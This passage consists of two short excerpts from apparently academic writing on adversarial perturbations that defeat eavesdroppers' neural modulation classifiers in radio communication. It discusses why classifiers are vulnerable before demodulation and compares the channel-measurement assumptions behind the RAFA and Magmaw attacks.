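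A modulation classifier can't round in this way because it doesn't yet know the constellation. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) places classification among the first steps an opponent takes to recover an intercepted signal. At that stage the network works on uncorrected samples, so even small changes reach its input. The opponent also lacks the known symbols that would help it estimate and subtract a repeated perturbation.

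A silent eavesdropper sends no beacons, so the attacker cannot measure the channel as RAFA does. Removing that measurement reduced RAFA's effect on FIRE by more than half. Magmaw's use of channel statistics is more realistic, provided the attacker can obtain suitable statistics without receiving a signal from the eavesdropper.
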